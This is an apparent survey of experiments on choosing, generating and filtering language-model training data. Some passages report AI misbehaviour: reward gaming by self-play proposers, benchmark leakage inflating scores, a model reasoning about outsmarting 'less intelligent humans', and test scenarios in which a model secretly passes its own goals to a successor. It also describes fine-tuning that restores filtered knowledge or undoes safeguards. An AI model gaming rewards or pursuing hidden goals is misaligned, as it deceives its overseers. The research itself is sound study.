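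Because a model that improves on one benchmark may get worse at other tasks, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PARETORSI-GYM*, asked agents to improve a model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code at once. In each of five rounds, an agent searched the public datasets on Hugging Face, chose up to 40,000 training examples and saw the model's results on five practice tests. The final scores came from questions the agent never saw. The three base models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters. At the round with the best practice score, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 had improved on the base models by an average of 2.3 points and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.6, while CheetahClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Flash had made them 0.3 points worse.

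Scores often fell again afterwards. In 24 of the 45 combinations of agent, model and subject, the final model did worse than the model with the best practice score. One agent's first round on Olmo 3 lowered the model's mathematics score by 20.1 points. The agent had picked short solutions to fit more examples within the token limit, and the model stopped reasoning at length. The agent discarded that version, switched to long solutions and recovered the loss with a seventh as many examples.

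In a separate test, an agent still found the data, but a person decided which examples to keep. These are the averages over the five subjects:

| Base model | Before | Best agent alone | Person selecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 45.2 | 46.9 | 46.5 |
| Ministral 3, 3 billion | 26.9 | 32.2 | 39.1 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 38.5 | 38.7 | 39.7 |

Most of the person's lead on Ministral comes from mathematics, where the person's score was 65.7 and the agent's was 34.6. This comparison is too small to show that people are generally better at choosing training data. Still, the agents made little use of their chance to examine the data. In 49 of 50 logged rounds, the agent chose its training set using previews, dataset descriptions and statistics, without opening any full examples.

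### Where the target comes from

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define self-improvement as a repeated process that runs without continuous human supervision. Their definition allows outside teachers, reward models and automatic tests. By that standard, several of these systems come close. But a process can run by itself and still depend on people for its goal, as all of these do:

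| Method | What a model decides | What people chose |
|---|---|---|
| RHO-LOSS, Rho-1, JEST | Which examples or tokens to learn from | The data for the reference model |
| DataRater | The weight of each document | The held-out text |
| OPUS | Part of each batch | The benchmarks behind the proxy set |
| AutoData | The selection rule | The held-out text or the CORE tests, and the available measurements |
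| DataMaster | Filters, scores and grading scheme | The pool and the written request |
| AutoTrainess | Data, format and training plan | The benchmark |
| ParetoRSI-Gym | Datasets, examples and some training settings | The five subjects and their tests |

Often one model selects the data and another learns from it. AutoData has a large commercial model choose data for a tiny one, whereas in OPUS and the reducible-loss methods the learner's own state helps determine the choice. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that the agents' choices hardly depended on the learner. On a scale from 0 (no shared datasets) to 1 (identical lists), two runs by the same agent overlapped by 0.24 on average, and two runs by different agents by 0.07. Runs by the same agent overlapped no more when the base model was the same than when it differed. Each agent seems to favour certain datasets whatever the base model.

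A model could instead favour text on which its loss has recently fallen. This would need no reference model, but it would reward learning anything, including the regularities of spam. Su and colleagues' selector, which is based on epiplexity (the amount of structure a limited learner can extract), also works without a target task and has the same weakness.

A broader target avoids tying the choice of data to a few benchmarks, but it also reduces the benefit of selection. AutoData's target was loss on text from the whole pool, and random selection was almost unbeatable. OPUS had a much narrower target and a visible gain on the tests that defined it. The experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the pattern makes sense because the more kinds of text a target includes, the fewer documents are useless for it. A system meant to do what people do needs a very broad target,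 so it may gain less from these methods than a specialized system would.

### Higher scores without more ability

A selector that tries many rules and keeps the best will also keep some that were merely lucky. If twenty rules are equally good and their scores vary by chance, the best score will average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. In a test of which document measurements helped most, Meng and colleagues report that GPT-5.5's best rules beat random selection by 1.7 to 2.1 standard deviations. Luck alone could explain leads of this size if chance gave the rules' scores the same standard deviation. But luck is a poor explanation for the small gain in their main test at 125 million parameters, because they trained three new models with the winning rule.

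A selector can also improve the form of the answers. In ParetoRSI-Gym, the largest single gain was in medicine, where Ministral's score rose from 23.65 to 38.46 percent. Part of that gain came from learning to end with the letter of an answer, which the original model often failed to do. In every subject except code, the hidden tests came from the same benchmark as the practice tests and had the same format, so they couldn't rule out this kind of improvement. In AutoTrainess, choosing data similar to the benchmark and changing the format of the prompt were among the steps most often followed by a higher score.

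Leakage is more serious, because a model that has trained on the test answers may have learned nothing else. AutoTrainess requires the agent to inspect 15 sampled benchmark questions and their expected answers after each evaluation. It also requires a check for leaked questions in the training data, but the agent does this check itself. ParetoRSI-Gym is stricter, as it withholds the answers, blocks the datasets that contain the tests, and rejects any example that shares a run of 13 words or word pieces with a test question. Reworded questions could still get through, as with Marin's data. OPUS has a related risk, because a search for pages similar to benchmark questions will also find pages that quote the questions, unless someone has removed those pages.

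### What happens to rare material

A reference model can only identify learnable text if it has learned something similar. Suppose the current model's loss on a Faroese essay is 7, and a reference model that has seen hardly any Faroese has a loss of 6.8. The reducible loss is 0.2, close to that of random characters, even though a model could learn a lot from more Faroese. Gradient methods have the same problem. If none of the benchmarks involves Faroese, training on the essay will probably reduce the proxy loss very little, and the essay will get a low score every time.

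Choosing part of the training set at random gives rare subjects some protection. AutoData's rule for loss fills a third of the set this way. If the pool contains 1,000 documents on an obscure subject, a fully random selection would include about 26 of them. AutoData's rule would be expected to include at least 9, even if the score rejected all the others. Most of the rules that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote instead divided the pool by topic, format or some measurement and filled a quota from each part. These quotas protect a rare subject only if it has its own category.

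DataMaster has no such protection, but it doesn't need it if the user wants a model for a single purpose. For a general system, the developer would have to know which rare subjects matter before setting the quotas. A random share doesn't require this knowledge, although it lets some bad documents through.

### What selection costs

Calculating the loss on a document takes about a third as much compute as training on it. If a model scores ten candidates and trains on one, scoring takes 10 units of compute and training takes 3, so each training document requires 13 units instead of 3. Selection therefore saves compute only if the model learns as much from one selected document as from more than four random ones. This doesn't include the compute for the reference model. Small scoring models can reduce the compute needed, but their scores may suit the large model less well.

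OPUS needs far less extra computing, about 4.7 percent according to Wang, Ouyang and colleagues. It scores only 512 tokens of each candidate (out of 6,144 for GPT-2 XL) and compresses the gradients before comparing them. That figure presumably excludes the initial search of the pool for documents similar to the benchmarks. Selection also uses up text. If a method keeps half of the candidates, training on 30 billion tokens takes 60 billion from the pool, which is a drawback for a developer running out of good text.

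An agent's search takes more compute at the start. By the usual approximation, one AutoData search of 200 rounds takes about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly five times as much as training the largest model in the study once. Measuring perplexity for the whole pool with a half-billion-parameter model would take another 4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. This compute would be a small fraction of a training run a thousand times larger, and a developer could reuse the selection rule that the search found. But the rule would have to keep working at that size, and AutoData's advantage in loss had already disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters.

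DataMaster is easier to justify on cost. Its calls to the language model average less than five dollars per selection, although scoring the examples also takes some computing on the developer's own machines. In 12 of 18 cases, it produced a better model using only 10,000 examples from a pool that someone had already collected for roughly the right purpose.

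## Experiments in which a model makes or seeks out its own data

A selection rule can only choose from documents that someone has already collected. Some researchers think this limit matters so much that a general intelligence will have to find or make new data for itself. Experiments in which a model does this have worked best where something outside the model could check the results.

### Arguments against a fixed dataset

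Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, expected learning programs to take over the design of AI, including the choice of what to learn from. This had partly happened in computer vision, where researchers first wrote rules for recognising objects, then designed features such as edge detectors and let a program combine them, and from about 2012 let networks learn the features too. Clune also pointed to evolution, a simple process that produced human minds, though only with an enormous amount of computation. His proposed algorithm would learn a network's structure, its learning rule and the environments in which it learns. He thought the environments were the hardest and least studied part.

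Clune's group built POET, an early system that invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. POET keeps the courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for its current walkers, and lets a walker from one course try another. Some of its walkers crossed courses that walkers trained only on those courses could not.

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argued more directly against fixed data. Any dataset leaves out some facts and stops changing once it is finished. An assistant trained on such a dataset to shop and book taxis for people would soon fall behind new products and events. Training in a simulator doesn't solve this, because even a simulator with many settings offers only the tasks its designers allowed for. They proposed an inner loop that trains on the current data and an outer loop that keeps looking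 for new data at the edge of what the system can do.

Jiang and colleagues' conclusion depends partly on their definition of general intelligence as a system that keeps adding tasks to its abilities without losing old ones. In *Software²*, a plainer version of the argument published in The Gradient, Jiang writes that a system without continual exploration cannot, by definition, meet this standard. A system with fixed data will therefore probably stop improving at some point, but that point could be above human level. An assistant can also look up this week's products without retraining. The argument is stronger for a system that has to learn unfamiliar skills as people do.

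In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) were more concerned with surpassing human abilities. They imagined an agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago, which might have explained physical events by spirits. To improve on those explanations, it would have had to test them against the world. Human raters impose a similar limit if they judge a plan without seeing its results, because they can't reward a better strategy they don't recognise. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. They grant that imitation is enough to reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, so their argument doesn't rule out a human-level system trained mostly on human text.

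Looking for data can be as simple as choosing which links to follow. Craw4LLM is a web crawler that visits pages in order of their estimated value for pretraining. It visited 21 percent of the pages, and models trained on what it collected reached over 95 percent of the performance of models trained on an ideal selection. However, the crawler can only find what people or other models have already put on the web.

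### Curiosity and the noisy television

An agent that looks for its own data needs a way to tell which data are worth having. One old method rewards it for surprise, measured as the error in its predictions, so that it leaves familiar places and explores new ones. But random static on a television is always unpredictable, so an agent can collect this reward forever by watching it. Similarly, a rule that selects whatever a model predicts worst keeps choosing random characters. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent change the channel. The agent learned to get through the maze far more slowly than it did without the television.

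Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a remedy in 1991, as part of his work on artificial curiosity. The agent gets its reward for learning progress:

$$r = L_\text{before} - L_\text{after}$$

The reward for progress is the drop in the agent's loss on the same observations after it has learned from them. Suppose the agent's error on a new game is 8 at first, then 5, 3 and 2, while its error on TV static stays at 8. Rewarding surprise would favor the static from the second visit on, whereas rewarding progress would give the agent 3, 2 and 1 for the game and nothing for the static. An agent rewarded for progress also leaves the game once it has no more to learn there, as infants do.

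Progress is harder to measure than surprise, because the agent has to keep some old observations to test itself on, and the difference between two noisy error measurements is noisier than either one. An agent rewarded for progress could also earn the same reward repeatedly by forgetting a game and learning it again. If a subject brought no visible improvement in the first hundred hours, the agent couldn't tell it from random static during that time.

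Progress on useless material, such as spam, also earns the reward, so The Gradient's article recommends also seeking variety and keeping the search close to tasks that people care about. Jiang adds that too tight a restriction could exclude odd tasks that later help the model learn useful ones.

### From AlphaZero to Absolute Zero

In a two-player game, a program can get a suitable opponent by playing against itself. The opponent improves as the program does, and the rules determine who has won. *SPADE* (2026) traces the method back to TD-Gammon, a 1995 backgammon program. By 2017, AlphaZero had used self-play to become stronger than any human player at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

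Most subjects have no opponent and no rules of this kind, so a model has to set itself problems and find out whether its answers are right. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used short computer programs for this. Their loop has four steps:

1. The model looks at a few of its earlier tasks and proposes a different one, usually a Python program with an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. The task is valid if the program produces the same output both times, without errors or forbidden packages.
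3. The model tries to solve the task. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples.
4. Python checks the answer, and the model gets one reward for solving tasks and another for proposing them.

The reward for proposing a task is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, except that it is zero if every attempt fails. A task that the model solves on two of eight attempts earns 0.75.

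The only example that Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. After training, they tested the models on programming and mathematics problems written by people:

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

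Larger Qwen models gained more. On tests resembling the training tasks, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps, while the two larger ones kept improving. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although the models had trained only on programs.

"Zero data" refers only to this stage of training, since all the models had already trained on a great deal of human text. The 7-billion-parameter coding model beat the best rival of its size, which had trained on 57,000 human-written problems, by 1.8 points, but the two had started from different Qwen models. When Absolute Zero started from the same model as the rival, it scored 46.8 and the rival scored 48.6. Qwen's own post-trained version of that model scored 46.7. Self-set tasks thus seem about as good as human-written ones for this purpose, and both may partly bring out abilities the model already had.

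Training the model to propose better tasks helped only a little. When Zhao and colleagues trained it only to solve tasks, its average score fell by 1.4 points. The average fell by 3 points when they removed the earlier examples, which encourage the model to propose something different. They also recommend human oversight, because the Llama model occasionally produced alarming reasoning, including a passage about outsmarting "less intelligent humans".

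### How self-set tasks go wrong

Absolute Zero's reward for proposals measures difficulty, which is only a rough substitute for learning progress. If the model attempts each task eight times and has a chance *p* of success on each attempt, the expected reward is

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^8$$

This is highest when *p* is about 0.26. A task might ask for the last two binary digits of a calculation much too long for the model to follow. There are four possible answers, so a guess is right 25 percent of the time. As with the noisy television, the proposer could earn nearly the highest possible reward with such tasks forever, while the solver learned nothing from them.

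*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) similarly argues that a clever enough proposer will always have strategies that stop the solver from learning anything useful. In chess or Go, a player can't win by making the game unlearnable. As partial remedies, the paper recommends tying the tasks closely to real material and limiting the amount of self-play.

R-Zero, another 2025 system, relies on a weaker check. It rewards the proposer most for problems the solver gets right half the time, according to *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), and it treats the solver's own majority answer as correct. If six of eight attempts at a sum give the same wrong answer, R-Zero treats that answer as correct and trains the solver to give it more often. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*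 reports that systems in which one model proposes problems and another solves them improve quickly at first, then become unstable or collapse within a few rounds because the proposer drifts towards trivial or unsolvable tasks.

Newer systems try to prevent this. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) keeps only optimisation problems that the model solves on some attempts but not all, and takes a fifth of each training set from older problems. SPICE bases its questions on existing documents, which the solver can't see. PasoDoble also draws on pretraining text, and *SPADE* reports that it kept improving past the level where R-Zero stopped. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the proposer and solver. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), one systematic study found that self-play depends on strict control of which tasks enter the training set and on a reward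 tied to something real. If either fails, training usually collapses.

Several of these remedies bring back outside material, such as human text, which is probably why they work. But relying on it weakens the claim that such a system can do without human data.

### A model that writes its own study notes

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let a model decide how to turn the material it was given into training data. Their method, SEAL, starts with a passage from an encyclopedia article. The model writes several sets of notes on what the passage implies, and the researchers train a separate copy of the model on each set. Each copy then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The model learns to write more notes like the set that produced the best answers.

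They tested a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, either on one passage at a time or on 200 passages together:

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's untrained notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and notes after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

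Training on the passage alone barely helped, even though the model could answer the questions when the passage was in its prompt. Restating the facts in other ways made them much easier to learn. After two rounds of SEAL, the small model's notes worked slightly better than those of the much stronger GPT-4.1, which had not practiced writing notes for this particular learner. Further rounds added little. Asking for longer notes also raised the scores, so a good prompt might have achieved part of the gain.

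SEAL still needs people to write the questions and answers for every passage. The researchers suggest that the model could write its own questions, but then it would also be marking its own work. Testing one set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds, so testing the 500 sets in two rounds one at a time would take four to six hours. When the model studied one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones gradually got worse, which is a serious problem for a system meant to keep learning.

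In another test, the model chose how to vary the examples in ARC puzzles and which training settings to use. It was right on 72.5 percent of attempts, up from 20 percent before SEAL training. The researchers had picked eight puzzles they knew a human-designed recipe could solve, so the result is weak evidence about harder ones. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a model could in principle write any program for changing itself, including one that collects data. SEAL and the follow-up experiment let it choose only training data and settings.

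### Rewriting the web

Developers use the same idea on a much larger scale. A model might turn a rambling forum thread about a slipping bicycle chain into a short article, or into questions and answers. The content still comes from the thread, but the rewrite is easier to read and looks more like the exchanges people later have with the model.

In 2024, Pratyush Maini and colleagues rewrote pages from C4, a noisy web dataset, and trained models on both the originals and the rewrites. They reported that pretraining was about three times as fast. In 2025, Feiyang Kang and colleagues compared several kinds of synthetic text by training over 1,000 models. Rewritten pages alone were no better than ordinary web text. When the data budget was large, a mixture with one third rewritten pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Textbook-style material that a model wrote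 from scratch did worse, and models trained on it alone had a clearly higher loss on many kinds of text. Using a rewriting model with more than about 8 billion parameters didn't reliably help.

These savings don't include the computing needed to write the text, which a developer can spread over several training runs. The results support using rewritten text to supplement human text, and they are consistent with the finding in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* that paraphrasing doesn't always work better than repeating the original text. A model that rewrites text can also drop an awkward detail or add a mistake, and a model trained on generated text can pick up traits of the model that wrote it that no reader would notice in the text.

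### Model collapse

If models train on text generated by earlier models, errors may build up from one generation to the next. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested this in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, fine-tuned the next model on that text, and so on. The models lost rare content first and later produced nonsense. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

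Chance alone can remove rare material. Suppose one of 100 documents is about beekeeping. A model learns the proportions exactly and writes 100 new documents, each with a 1 percent chance of being about beekeeping. The next model trains only on those:

| Generations of generated text | Chance that beekeeping has disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

Once a subject is gone from the data, no later model can bring it back. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains that real models add further errors, because a network can't represent the data exactly and training doesn't find the best possible network.

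Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers don't throw away their old data. If the original 100 documents stay in the training set, beekeeping can't disappear. For a simple linear model, they showed that the error after *n* generations is *n* times the original error if each new batch replaces the last. If the batches accumulate, it is

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}$$

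times the original error. This is 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65. Experiments with small language models and image models showed the same contrast.

Whether this counts as avoiding collapse depends on the comparison. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing much worse than with the same amount of natural data. In the linear example, ten batches of real data would have cut the error to roughly 0.1 times the original, so a model at 1.55 times the original has collapsed badly by that standard. The choice of comparison also helps reconcile two claims that seem incompatible. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that keeping even 1 percent real data changes the outcome fundamentally, while *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its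 dataset grows. A developer can prevent runaway decline quite easily, but generated text may still be a poor substitute for more human text.

Checking generated data can make them more useful. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that generates many candidate questions, picks those aimed at the current model's weaknesses and gets the answers from a strong, trusted source. Each new model starts from the same base model, rather than the previous model, and trains on all the checked data so far. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that with an imperfect checker, the model improves at first, but over many rounds it moves towards what the checker treats as correct, and the early gains may level off or reverse.

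Nobody controls the loop on the open web, where models train on text that other models wrote. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the known remedies assume a developer who controls the loop, knows which model wrote the text, or has labels for it. Developers still have crawls from before AI-written text was common, so it is unlikely to replace human text completely. Newer subjects are more exposed because those crawls don't cover them.

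### Where something outside the model can check the answer

A model can generate a million answers in any subject, but the subjects differ in how well anything else can check them:

| Subject | Outside check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | The rules | Almost nothing within the game |
| Computer code | Running it and testing the result | Whether the program does what the user wanted |
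| Formal mathematics | A proof checker | Whether the theorem is interesting or says what its author meant |
| Ordinary mathematics | A known final answer | Faulty reasoning that happens to end correctly |
| Engineering and experimental science | A physical trial | Rare failures and effects that appear much later |
| History, law, ethics, literature and most advice | People, documents or another model | Whatever the judges get wrong |

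Code and formal mathematics have the best combination of breadth and easy checking. Absolute Zero's gains in mathematics suggest that practice in one checkable subject can help in another, but its tests covered only subjects with definite answers.

Physical trials are just as independent of the model's judgments, but they are much slower. AlphaProof generated a hundred million proofs, whereas a system that tests one crop treatment per season would get one result per field per year. Simulators are faster, but the system can only discover what the simulator contains, which is the limitation Jiang and colleagues described. For everyday help, Silver and Sutton suggest using measurements such as heart rate or exam results as rewards, and using feedback from the user to correct those rewards. A Spanish exam is an outside check on a tutor, but a pupil may take it only once a year, and a tutor rewarded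 for the result might teach only what is on the exam.

In the remaining subjects, a model can judge answers itself, which may help when recognising a good answer is easier than writing one. Zweiger and colleagues consider such methods fundamentally limited by how well the model can currently evaluate answers. Generating more answers doesn't remove the need for people to judge a disputed reading of a poem or advice to a grieving friend, and the developer still has to decide whose judgment to use.

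## Experiments that remove or add particular content

A developer also has to decide what a model should know and how it should behave, and high test scores don't show that either choice was right. A model that does well on biology exams may also be able to help someone use biology to cause harm. To study such problems, researchers remove one kind of content from a training set, or add some, and compare the resulting model with one trained on the original set. This differs from quality filtering because the removed documents may be accurate and well written.

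### Keeping a model ignorant

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer could prevent a model from learning biology that might help someone cause serious harm. They used a harmless stand-in, the related but safe facts covered by a public multiple-choice test called WMDP-Bio. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program checks each document against a list of technical terms, which a language model drew up from specialised papers. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stay in the training set. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents pass at this point.
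2. A small classifier reads the rest and removes only those that are about the unwanted topics. A page on washing vegetables might mention pathogens several times, and this stage should let it through.

Running the word list and the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, mostly from DCLM. In pretraining they used only the word list, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents. In a smaller final stage of training they tried both versions of the filter. The word list alone removed 9.36 percent of the documents, and the word list followed by the classifier removed 4.96 percent. They repeated a little of the filtered text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

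A model can get 46 percent of the questions in WMDP-Bio right by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models scored at chance level on that version. They showed no clear loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, though the researchers warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

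Developers can also teach a finished model to withhold what it knows, but the knowledge usually remains in the weights, and a small amount of further training can make the model reveal it again. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards did. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid the post-training safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much, but they think finding suitable text may be a greater obstacle than the computing.

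A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When the prompt contained the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A post-training safeguard helped in this case, and combining it with filtering protected better overall than either did alone, though no combination withstood every attack in the study.

The researchers also tried adding false information about the unwanted topics, hoping that a misinformed model would be even harder to retrain than an ignorant one. This had no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' test scores. A model can still learn a subject's vocabulary from false text, which may be enough to improve its guesses on a multiple-choice test.

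### A narrower filter and a smaller effect

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported a similar experiment with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, carried out at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. They compared six ways of recognising harmful documents. One uses the reducible-loss idea in reverse, flagging a document if a model specialised in harmful text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does.

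The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that get flagged. A perfect classifier scores 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, scored 0.96 when given only a description of what to flag. A much smaller model trained for the purpose scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on the whole pretraining set.

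But the test documents were artificial, and the ranking didn't carry over to real ones. Filtering with the small classifier and then checking with the large model produced a model that scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The small classifier alone was a much better filter, despite its lower F1 score.

With the chosen filter, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the model's lead over guessing fell from 8.7 to 5.8 points, which Chen and colleagues describe as a 33 percent reduction. The reduction is modest, since the model had little of the knowledge WMDP measures to begin with and kept two thirds of it. Scores for ordinary chemistry and biology, code and prose did not drop significantly, and the results for mathematics were noisy. O'Brien and colleagues had deliberately removed too much rather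 than too little, which may partly explain their larger effect. The models and test versions also differed.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the lost knowledge, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested this with protein language models. These models learn to predict hidden parts of protein sequences, much as other language models learn to predict words. The researchers, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, removed one sensitive group of proteins from the training data and trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

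Filtering lowered performance on the removed group of proteins but hardly changed performance on others. The drop was greater in larger models. On one task, a filtered model gained 99 percent as much from the increase in size as an unfiltered one on other proteins. On the removed group it gained only about 36 percent as much, though the margin of error was wide. This trend is the opposite of what we would see if larger models were better at working out the missing material from everything else they had learned, which is a plausible worry about filtering. But the trend may not hold for a general system, because a protein model can't reason in words or look anything up.

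Further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. Larger models needed more computing, but the amount was modest even for the largest. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone who has the relevant data. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that obtaining suitable text would be the main obstacle, since someone who already has the data doesn't face it.

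### Text about AI

Pretraining data contain novels about murderous computers, complaints about chatbots and research papers on how an AI system might deceive its developers. A model learns to predict this text, and developers then use it to write the replies of an AI assistant. If most of the AI systems in its training data behave badly, the model may predict that the assistant will too. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They call it self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means pursuing goals that a system's developers didn't intend.

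One experiment compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on roughly 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary data. The second was trained on data filtered with a word list, which removed most discussion of AI and passages about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter took out 9.3 percent of the pretraining data. The third and fourth were trained on the ordinary data plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, including news articles, textbook chapters and stories. In these documents, an AI system in a high-stakes situation chose between a good and a bad course of action and explained its choice. The AI system always made the good choice in the third model's documents and the bad choice in the fourth's.

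Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly pass on its own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. Another 1,503 questions, based on textbooks, had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action before any post-training:

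| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding 1 percent of well-chosen text had a much larger effect than removing 9 percent, and doing both worked about as well as only adding text. A developer might therefore add examples of good conduct and leave AI safety research in the training data, so that the model can still help with that research.

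The comparison has some weaknesses. Guessing between two options would give 50 percent, so the ordinary model had only a slight preference for the good action. The filter removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI as well as alarming material, so the experiment can't show what removing only the alarming part would do. The added text closely targeted the test, averaging about 2,800 documents per matched question. The unmatched questions are a better check, but they had the same format, and the same language model wrote them. Choosing the right answer on a questionnaire is also much easier than behaving well during a long task with real tools.

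Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still picked the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with the good examples. In several settings, though, post-training made the model with the good examples slightly worse, possibly because the post-training safety material dealt mostly with harmful requests from users and had little on deception or the pursuit of power.

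Most of the benefit came even when the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining, so a developer could try the method without starting again. Adding the documents lowered average performance over seven benchmarks by up to 4 percentage points. That drop is larger than the gain from many tested quality filters, so a developer who judged data only by benchmark scores would probably reject these documents.

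### Compassion that fades

A much smaller experiment had a less lasting effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to make an existing 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1, give more weight to animal welfare. They chose this value partly because ordinary post-training pays little attention to it, so any change would be easy to attribute to the experiment. A language model wrote about 3,000 documents in the style of policy papers and institutional reports. The documents described concern for animal welfare as part of competent decision-making and as a natural trait of helpful AI systems, but never told the reader to care about animals.

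The model trained on these documents scored 77 percent on a new 26-question test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 percent for a model trained on compassionate answers to questions. It also showed more compassion towards people, and did no worse on standard tests of safety and ability. But after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, its advantage disappeared. This is hard to reconcile with Brazilek and Tidmarsh's claim that the effect survives conventional fine-tuning.

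The comparison gave the documents an advantage, because the model trained on them learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the other model from only 0.19 million. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the test answers, so it may have given higher grades to answers phrased like its own writing.

Tice and colleagues used about a thousand times as many synthetic tokens as Brazilek and Tidmarsh, and mixed them into pretraining. Brazilek and Tidmarsh added theirs to a finished model and trained only a small set of extra weights. These differences could explain why the first effect survived later training on millions of conversations while the second didn't survive 5,000 examples. A developer who wants a value to last would have to test for it after all the later training, because a good score straight after training on the documents is a poor predictor of whether the value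 will last.

### The case for keeping toxic text

Developers often filter insults, slurs and threats out of pretraining data. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that this makes a model less likely to produce such text but also worse at recognising it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues argued that including some toxic text in pretraining can make the finished model less toxic.

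Their argument depends on how a network stores concepts. Inside a language model, a concept often corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of the numbers with which the network represents a text. A network has to represent many more concepts than it has numbers, so some of the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of concept *i* by its largest overlap with any other:

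$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here *v* is a direction of length 1. Suppose toxicity has the direction (1, 0) and medicine has (0.8, 0.6). The overlap is 0.8, so reducing toxicity by one unit also reduces medicine by 0.8, and the model gets worse at medical text. If medicine had the direction (0.28, 0.96), the same change would reduce it by only 0.28. In a tiny network trained on artificial sequences, Li and colleagues found that rare patterns had high entanglement, which fell as the patterns became more common. A model trained on little toxic text may therefore have no direction for toxicity that is well separated from other features, so suppressing toxicity would damage them too.

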